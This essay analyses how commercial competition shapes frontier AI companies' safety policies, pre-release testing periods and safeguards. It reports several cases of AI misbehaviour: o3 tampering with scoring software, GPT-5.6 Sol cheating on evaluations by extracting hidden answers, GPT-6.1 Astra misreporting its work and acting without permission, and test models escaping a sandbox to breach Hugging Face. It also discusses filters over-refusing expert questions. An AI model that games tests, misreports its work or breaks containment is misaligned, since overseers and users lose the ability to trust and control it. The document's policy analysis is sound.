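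Airlines could also compete on price after the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. Critics feared that they would save money on maintenance, but flying continued to become safer. This is weaker evidence than the hospital study, because aircraft and air traffic control were improving anyway, and safety might have improved faster without the pressure on fares. But it counts against the idea that price competition inevitably makes a dangerous industry more dangerous. Passengers can't inspect an engine, but they hear about crashes, and an airline that has one loses many customers as well as an aircraft. The government also kept its safety rules when it stopped controlling fares.

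| Market | What customers can judge | Price | What happened with more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car inspections in New York and Chile | Whether the car passes | Fixed or capped | Stations passed more cars |
| English hospitals | Results, with a doctor's help | Fixed | Fewer patients died |
| US airlines | Crashes, but not maintenance | Free after 1978 | Flying kept getting safer, for several possible reasons |
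| Protein structures | Quality, but credit depends on being first | None | Scientists worked faster and less carefully |

Visible quality helps only if customers reward it. Anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure, yet scientists still rush because journals and colleagues give so much credit for being first. Car owners can tell which garages are strict, and they avoid those garages.

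Fixing the price does not protect safety by itself either. It stops a firm from offering a lower price by cutting safety spending that customers can't see, such as spending on a sensor that a car buyer never sees working. But firms then compete entirely on other things customers notice, which in vehicle inspection was leniency.

A company that sells a language model resembles the garage in some ways and the hospital in others. A user notices when a model refuses a request, and can try another company's model within a minute. If the request was for help with a cyberattack, the victims would be strangers to both the user and the company, like the people who breathe a car's fumes. But a bank that uses a model to answer its customers wants safeguards against false statements and leaked data, because those mistakes would cost it money. The evidence from other industries suggests that competition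 would strengthen the safeguards that protect paying customers and weaken those that protect everyone else. A measure that combines all of a company's safeguards could hide both changes.

### Measuring the effect in AI companies

None of these studies isolates the effect of competition on a real AI company's safeguards. El and Zou come closest in subject, but they trained the models themselves and did not study any company's decisions. The best causal evidence comes from the studies of garages, hospitals and biologists.

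Their methods would be difficult to apply to frontier developers. Barahona and colleagues could compare 13 towns that gained a competitor with 49 that did not. Only a handful of frontier developers exist, and when one releases a strong model, all the others face it on the same day, so there is no similar, unaffected company to compare them with. Each also releases only a few major models a year, which might be enough to detect an effect as large as Chile's but would not be enough to detect one as small as New York's.

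Comparing products within a company might work better. If a developer has close rivals in coding but few in medical research, researchers could compare its safeguards in the two areas, provided the dangers are similar. A survey experiment like Hill and Stein's would be easier still. Researchers could describe a planned release to professional model testers, tell a random half that a rival will launch next month, and ask everyone which tests they would run.

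## What frontier AI companies have promised, and their exceptions for competitors

There are too few frontier developers for the kind of statistics that exposed lenient inspection garages, but their published safety policies give some evidence of how much competitive pressure they expect. The policies are only weak evidence of how the companies will behave under that pressure, because they were written in advance.

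### How a frontier safety policy works

In a frontier safety policy, a company names abilities that would make a model dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and promises certain safeguards once a model has them. The point at which a promise takes effect is called a capability threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds:

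- **High.** In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model.
- **Critical.** In hacking, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, and it promised to halt development until it had specified what they should be.

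OpenAI's staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. A group of senior employees reviews both and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer usually decide. Neither company's policy gives a regulator or an outside auditor a veto.

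What these promises require depends largely on the meaning of words such as "sufficient". One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI included an exception for competitors in the 15 April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

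The full framework is stricter. OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" that a rival had developed or released such a system. It could then lower its own safeguards in that area only if it:

- judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledged the change
- kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shared information to support that claim.

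A company that followed these conditions could not cut safeguards just because a rival was about to launch, and it could not undercut the rival either.

The exception has some logic. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model to provide it, so safeguards at different companies don't back each other up the way safety layers in one car do. Suppose an attacker tries two models, one from a careless company whose safeguards fail half the time and one from OpenAI, whose safeguards fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the attacker succeeds 50.5% of the time. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards until they failed 10% of the time, the attacker would succeed 55% of the time. If the careless company had no safeguards, the attacker would always succeed, whatever OpenAI did.

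Small adjustments by several companies can add up. With one careless company and three careful ones, the attacker in this example starts with a 51% chance of success. If the careful companies loosen their safeguards one after another, the chance rises to 56%, then 60%, then 64%. Each could argue that its own change added only four or five percentage points, and each would still be far more careful than the worst company.

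Rivals can also affect OpenAI's safeguards less conspicuously, because the review group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This is part of every review, so it does not trigger the special conditions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but readers might struggle to tell how much the risk from rivals' models affected the decision.

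A use of the formal exception should be easier to spot, since OpenAI has promised to announce it, but nobody appears to have reported one. The framework's hardest test so far came from OpenAI's model Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI paused certain training, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

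In this case OpenAI added protection at considerable cost. But in 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model became this capable, and it was still rewriting the rules two weeks before it confirmed that a model had reached that level. Setting a strict standard is harder when the model already exists and customers are waiting for it.

OpenAI also narrowed its promises in 2025 without mentioning rivals. It stopped using the framework to track models' persuasive abilities, saying these did not fit its definition of severe harm. A company that can rewrite its own policy can loosen it without an exception for competitors, though an exception with stated conditions is more transparent than an unannounced revision.

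### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into levels, with stricter levels for more dangerous models. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

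The main revisions below come from the version history kept by Anthropic (2026) and from the policy's own changelog.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps the promise to pause, makes the required safeguards less specific, and allows six months between full evaluations instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define tests for the next level of danger before building models at the current one |
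| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires the main security standard to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of rivals, and adds regular public reports on risk |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect its public mission, request outside reviews |
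| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the threshold for AI that automates AI research |

Anthropic gave practical reasons for loosening some details in the early revisions. For example, it said that testing every three months had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. Version 3.0 made a much larger change by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

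The difference matters most for very capable models. Anthropic thinks that once AI can replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, every developer should be able to show that even attackers backed by the most powerful states are unlikely to steal the developer's models and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to complete ambitious research projects on security, but it does not promise to keep those attackers out.

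So Anthropic removed a promise that would have enforced its safety layers, but it did not remove a layer. It is unclear whether this raised risk, because the old policy had never forced a long public halt and the company might have rewritten it rather than obey it. But the evidence on motive is more direct than anything in the Uber or Tesla files. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

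Anthropic was responding to pressure it expected. It wrote in its policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for, and that sentence was still there in July 2026.

A company's own explanation also deserves some suspicion, since blaming competitors is more flattering than admitting that a promise had become burdensome. Anthropic may also have wanted to escape a rule that it could no longer apply with confidence. Two weeks before version 3.0, it announced that its latest model did not cross an important threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Competition would make that problem worse, because it is harder to justify stopping over an uncertain test result when a rival won't stop.

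Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so doing so did not break its terms. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because it holds when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. If the company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, its rivals and the public have little reason to rely on it.

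### When Anthropic would still wait

Version 3's appendix on competitors contains two commitments to delay. Both apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research, or soon will. The last row of the table shows the case that most resembles a race.

| Situation | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a clear lead | Usual requirements | Delays until it can make a strong safety case, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
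| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Usual requirements | Matches or exceeds them, and delays if necessary |
| The race is close and at least one rival is careless | May lower its safeguards, on the conditions above | No commitment to delay, but may choose to |

Anthropic has therefore promised to wait in the two situations where waiting puts it at the least disadvantage. A company with a clear lead can delay with less risk of being overtaken, and a company whose rivals are all careful risks less by being careful too. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the danger is greatest when competitors know they are close, but Anthropic has promised no delay in a close race unless all its rivals are careful.

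The condition about rivals is also hard to meet, because it covers all of them. Suppose Anthropic has five close rivals and each has an 80% chance of adopting strong safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is 33%. Anthropic also needs "strong evidence" that its rivals have adopted these safeguards, which they may be unwilling or unable to provide.

Anthropic's latest revision makes its delay commitments less likely to apply by settling a doubtful case. If AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles grow enough to keep overall progress at its earlier pace, Anthropic does not count this as the dramatic acceleration that can trigger the threshold. It argues that such a trend might well continue without speeding up further. That is reasonable if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, but it would not cover a company that has come to depend heavily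 on AI to do its research without progressing any faster.

Anthropic has at least made it hard to cite competitors in secret as a reason to go ahead. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models pose risks anyway, its public risk report must compare its safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic can still redact sensitive details.

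### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said in February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols in its Frontier Safety Framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's exception, which applies after a particular rival has behaved carelessly, because it could apply when other developers have simply done nothing.

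In its framework of the same month, Meta defined danger by asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a competitor had already released a model that could give the same help, Meta's model might fall below the threshold without any separate exception for competitors.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has joined the others in one set of promises that does not depend on such comparisons. On 29 September 2026, it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

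A joint promise should ease companies' fear of acting alone, as the carmakers' 2016 pledge on automatic braking did. But that pledge relied on a test that a car either passed or failed, and a two-page accord can hardly define such a test for AI models. Three of the accord's four layers are also inside the company, where managers determined to launch could weaken all three at once. Only the external auditor offers much protection against such a common-cause failure.

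### Promising alone or waiting for others

Anthropic's argument against promising alone is strongest when a careful company can't slow its rivals. If it stops, the rest continue, and it loses the income and advanced models it needs for safety research. Gan's model of three developers is consistent with this, since a limit on speed lost most of its benefit when only one developer followed it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that OpenAI made a similar argument in December 2026, when it called for shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing, because a company that holds back alone can fall behind.

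The weakness of this argument is that every company can use it. Each may sincerely believe that it is more careful than its rivals and should stay ahead of them. If they all act on that belief, none of them slows down, even though each would have been willing to slow down if the others did too.

Conditional promises can solve this problem or make it permanent. Suppose two companies each promise to keep a month of testing as long as the other does. If each expects the other to test, both will, and neither gains by stopping. But they can also both skip the month without breaking their promises, if each expects the other to skip it. The outcome depends on which company moves first and whether the other can see what the first one does. Outside inspectors could help by giving each company some evidence about its rivals.

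Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a company can also change its rivals' behaviour by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes one way it works. When a recruit has chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

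This is plausible for inexpensive practices that employees notice, but less plausible for a long delay. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that the trade is bad if even the best company's standards are too low.

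### A pause that the policy did not promise

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model follows human intentions and values). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he could extend the delay in January if progress was unsatisfactory. OpenAI has also said that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that doing so set it back against competitors.

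These pauses count against the idea that competition makes any one-sided delay impossible. Anthropic's shares even rose by about 7% when the market opened, but the company had been listed for less than two weeks and rumours about a breakthrough in code-breaking were circulating, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the pause. Six weeks is also a short pause. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that rivals will pace themselves once the danger is high enough. Two leading companies slowing down in the same year fits that prediction, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that both had built AI models with alarming hacking skills.

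Anthropic's proposal for a waiting period gives a rough idea of how much it is prepared to do alone. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try this itself for 14 days. Part of the difference may be ordinary caution about an untested procedure. The rest is probably due to the competitive disadvantage of waiting before others do.

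Anthropic has also kept some of its softer promises. It replaced parts of the old policy with public goals and grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished this work in October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals can produce useful work, but a company will tend to choose ones that don't require it to stop.

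### Independent grades

The best-known independent scorecard is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, and a panel of outside experts graded eight companies.

| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
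| xAI | D |
| Meta | D |

No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The experts who gave the grades are independent of the companies, but they relied mainly on public documents and the companies' survey answers. A company that tests carefully but publishes little can therefore score worse than one that publishes an impressive policy and follows it loosely. This makes the grades more useful for comparing how much companies have promised and disclosed than for judging how well their safeguards work. The grades also predate Anthropic's version 3.0.

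### What the law requires

Voluntary policies have had a lasting influence on legislation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that such policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Most of the resulting rules govern what companies must document and disclose, and few specify a safeguard.

| Measure | Status | Does it fix a safeguard? |
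|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, signed in September 2025 | No. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose its contents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, signed in December 2025 | No. It takes a similar approach |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Partly. Companies set their own limits on risk, but must not proceed if a model exceeds them |
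| White House Accord | Voluntary | Partly. It calls for controls and audits, with no legal penalty |
| Amodei's outline for a US law | Proposal | Yes. It includes testing, inspectors inside companies and limits on speed |

California's SB 53 comes close to turning a company's promises into law, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But these duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company can also change its legally required framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

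Companies can also limit which promises the law covers. Anthropic handles California's SB 53 in a separate compliance document and calls its main policy voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) likewise published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for SB 53 and the EU code. In it, OpenAI says it will keep using its older framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Separate documents make sense because the laws define catastrophic risk differently than the companies do, but they also mean that breaking a voluntary promise may not break the law.

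Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code promise more. They agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and to hold back or withdraw a model that exceeds it. Each company sets its own limit, so a careless one can set it high, but European regulators can challenge that choice under the AI Act, the binding law behind the code. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, but the AI Act still requires it to assess and reduce serious risks.

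In the United States, the federal government has relied on companies to supervise themselves. Mascellino reports that President Trump called the White House Accord morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Amodei's outline would go much further by setting binding requirements for every US developer, which would remove much of the reason for exceptions for competitors. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law.

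## Time allowed for safety testing before AI models are released

A company can run every test in its safety policy and still give testers too little time to find many of a model's faults before release. Outsiders can rarely tell when a company has cut testing short. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, because its staff and outside testers have talked to reporters.

### What testers need the time for

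Before a release, company staff and outside specialists test the model on hacking tasks, ask it about dangerous viruses, watch for deception and look for phrasings that get past its refusals. Running an existing test may take only hours, but interpreting the result takes longer. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, or it may have hit a bug in the testers' software.

In 2024, METR, a research non-profit that measures what models can do without human help, had access to OpenAI's o1-mini for only 12 days and o1-preview for only six, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the models' abilities because many of their failures looked fixable.

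Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can reuse public tests and try simple prompts, but they usually have no time to design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. Under the EU code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. But longer periods tie up the developer's staff and may delay the launch. The developer may also keep changing the model, so that the testers study a different version from the one it releases.

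Testers had up to six months to evaluate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A person familiar with the work told the Financial Times that testers found some dangerous capabilities two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A one-week test might have missed those capabilities.

A short test misses less if the testers work faster. Suppose a team takes 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and is equally likely to find it on any day it is still looking. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60), which gives 11% for one week, 37% for four weeks and 95% for six months. If automation made the team ten times as productive, the one-week chance would rise to 69%. So a shorter period doesn't always mean less testing, but to make up for the lost time, automation would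 have to speed up the search for unknown dangers as well as the checks for known ones.

### The week before GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Testers squeezed the evaluations under OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework into one week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before that testing began.

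An OpenAI representative told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". In April, the team had anticipated the problem. It held practice runs and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The representative said the team decided afterwards not to do it that way again.

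The fallback plan was a sensible form of redundancy, but OpenAI would have used it only if the rushed tests had found a problem. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to review the results. The same deadline therefore weakened both the tests and the review meant to catch their mistakes, a possible common-cause failure.

GPT-4o also received testing outside that week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 external testers who worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, including about ten weeks before the launch. The card also covers testing from about six weeks after the launch, so OpenAI must have published it well after people had started using the model.

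### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week and that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI.

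OpenAI had promised to give models extra training on specialised material, such as biology data, to find out how dangerous a determined user could make them. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, versions saved before training is complete, instead of the model it would release. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

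The contrast between six months and a few days is partly misleading, because six months was the whole testing period for GPT-4, while "days" describes how long some testers had with a newer model. Other testers had longer with o3, which OpenAI was preparing to launch when the story appeared. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives METR's testing period as 15 days, but METR wrote in its own report, which miclchen quotes, that it did the work in "only three weeks". The two figures may cover different things, such as access to the model and time spent analysing the results.

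In that time, METR still found that o3 tampered with the scoring software in 5 of 24 attempts at a task to make a program run faster. But METR warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances about a model's safety by testing it after it is fully trained, and that developers might also need to let them test models during development.

### What the published records show

The table combines data from system cards, evaluators' reports and miclchen's list of testing periods. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research for that list, and miclchen only spot-checked the results. The list also covers only models with a published testing period, so it may not be representative.

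| Model | Released | Outside tester's access | What it tested | System card at launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR, 7 days | Working without human help | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None published | None published | No card |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR, 15 days | Working without human help | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR, 3 weeks | Working without human help | Yes |
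| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research, less than a week | Deception | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Apollo Research, less than 12 days | Alignment, with no formal assessment | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | METR, period not stated | Long software tasks | Yes |

Testing time in these records rose and fell rather than declining steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from one week to three between February and August 2025, when the Financial Times story appeared, and then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Other testers had less time. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, had GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. The larger drop seems to have come earlier, between GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of late 2024.

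Most of the periods fall well short of the EU code's 20 business days. The closest is GPT-5's, which METR first received four weeks before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before a launch, and that developers decide whether to grant it.

Anthropic's outside testers have had some of the shortest testing periods. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint 12 days before the launch and had less than 12 days for testing. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time to develop. This is one of the clearest cases on record of a release schedule preventing a safety test, though Anthropic also had its own tests and other outside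 testers.

A system card's publication date doesn't show whether the model was tested for long enough. According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI may still have run safety tests, but outsiders could not check which ones. A card published on time may also contain mistakes. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on launch day, 3 September, and 19 days later corrected its results on a health test that it had set up wrongly.

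### The companies' reply

OpenAI says that automation lets it test models faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The claim is plausible for tests that already exist. Once someone has spent two months discovering a danger in GPT-4, a program can check the next model for it overnight. The claim is less convincing for undiscovered dangers, because a person still has to think of what to look for.

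Companies can also argue that frequent releases differ less from one another, so each needs less testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 comes close to this argument. Anthropic says Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that it found no new worrying behaviour in Opus 5. If a more capable model has passed a test of dangerous knowledge, a weaker one will probably pass too.

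The argument works less well for honesty and obedience, which can get worse from one version to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was more often dishonest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, The Wall Street Journal). A company that had relied on the previous model's good results would have missed both faults.

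The decision is also good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, because OpenAI had planned to release the model within weeks and gave up that date in a crowded market. But both faults would have harmed paying customers, so the decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would delay a release over a fault that mainly endangers other people.

### Testing has become harder

The Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some testers who used to have weeks with a model now have days. It also describes problems that more time alone wouldn't solve. Larger tests use more computing power and have become very expensive. Several groups often share one connection to the model, with a limit on its use, so they may spend part of the testing period waiting.

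Good test material is expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws. He said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Models have also started to cheat on tests. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested the same way. For example, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

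| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. With an extra month, it might have repaired some of the tasks, but running the same test for longer would have produced more cheating to interpret. METR still concluded, from other test scores and the general trend in AI, that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

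Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to contain them, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed it had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach.

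A longer testing period therefore helps only if the testers can contain the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued after the breach that outsiders should test models during training, because a dangerous model can do harm long before its release. OpenAI has moved some of its own testing earlier. Versions of Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them as coding agents, and then went through a period of restricted use inside the company.

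### Whether competition shortened the tests

Insiders can reliably describe the testing schedule. A tester knows when the model arrived and when the results were due, and OpenAI's representative confirmed the most damaging detail of the GPT-4o story, that the tests took a single week. Insiders are less reliable on how common such schedules are, because the eight people who spoke to the Financial Times, like the former Uber employees who talked to reporters, may have been the unhappiest.

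Testers who speak openly may have the opposite bias. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because the companies give access voluntarily. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before it was published. METR said that the review had not changed its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information.

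Insiders' explanations of why tests were shortened are mostly opinion. The Financial Times attributed the shorter tests to competition, but one tester of o3 gave a slightly different reason: "there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". A company with no rivals would also want to meet demand quickly. The GPT-4o account describes a launch date that OpenAI's leaders chose, but doesn't link it to another company's plans. No published message shows a company shortening a test because a rival was about to launch.

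Competition is still probably part of the explanation. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had fewer close rivals, and testing time fell sharply as others caught up. But OpenAI also gained experience and automated some of its tests over the same period, and GPT-4 may have needed unusually long testing because so much about it was new.

### Evidence that could settle it

Companies could publish figures that would show whether the shorter periods have weakened testing:

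- the total effort on each model, in working hours, computing power and number of attempts
- the day on which testers found each serious fault
- the differences between the version they tested and the version the company released
- the serious faults that came to light only after release.

OpenAI's defence would be much stronger if the total testing effort stayed the same while the number of days fell. The dates on which testers found each fault would be even more useful. Testing can probably end after a week if testers find nearly all the serious faults in the first three days, but it ended too soon if they were still finding them on the last day.

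The number of faults found after release can be a misleading measure of whether testers had enough time, because far more people look for faults in a popular model. A fairer check would give the same testers another month with the model after launch and count the new faults they find. This would not delay the release, so competition is a poor reason to refuse it.

### Government access as a brake

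Government testing could limit how far companies shorten these periods. A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the EU code's figure for a proper evaluation. Independent testers could work during the same period without further delaying the launch, and a company would lose less by waiting if its American rivals also had to wait.

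OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) says the limited release was meant to allow time for assessments of the model's capabilities. The public release followed 13 days later, on 9 July.

But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company can comply while giving officials much less time. Officials may also concentrate on hacking and weapons and leave deception to others. Government testers have not always had more time than other testers, either. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to test Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, including at least two or three days of trying to break the model's safeguards.

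## Safeguards weakened, kept and added in released AI models

AI companies can change a model's safeguards after release because the model runs on their own servers. Loosening a safeguard in a model already in use is the closest parallel to Tesla disabling radar in cars it had already sold. Outsiders know of only a few such changes, and the evidence that they reduced protection is much stronger for some than for others.

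### What a safeguard costs

False alarms give AI companies a reason to loosen filters, just as phantom braking gave Uber a reason to delay its cars' braking. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported on filters that screen both what a user types and what the model writes. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. OpenAI's later monitoring of Astra had a similar overhead, about 20%.

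The filters wrongly flag specialist questions much more often than average. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions on one standard chemistry test, but 26% on a harder test written for graduate-level experts. Although a student would hardly notice the filters, a working chemist might find a quarter of her questions blocked and switch to a competitor's model.

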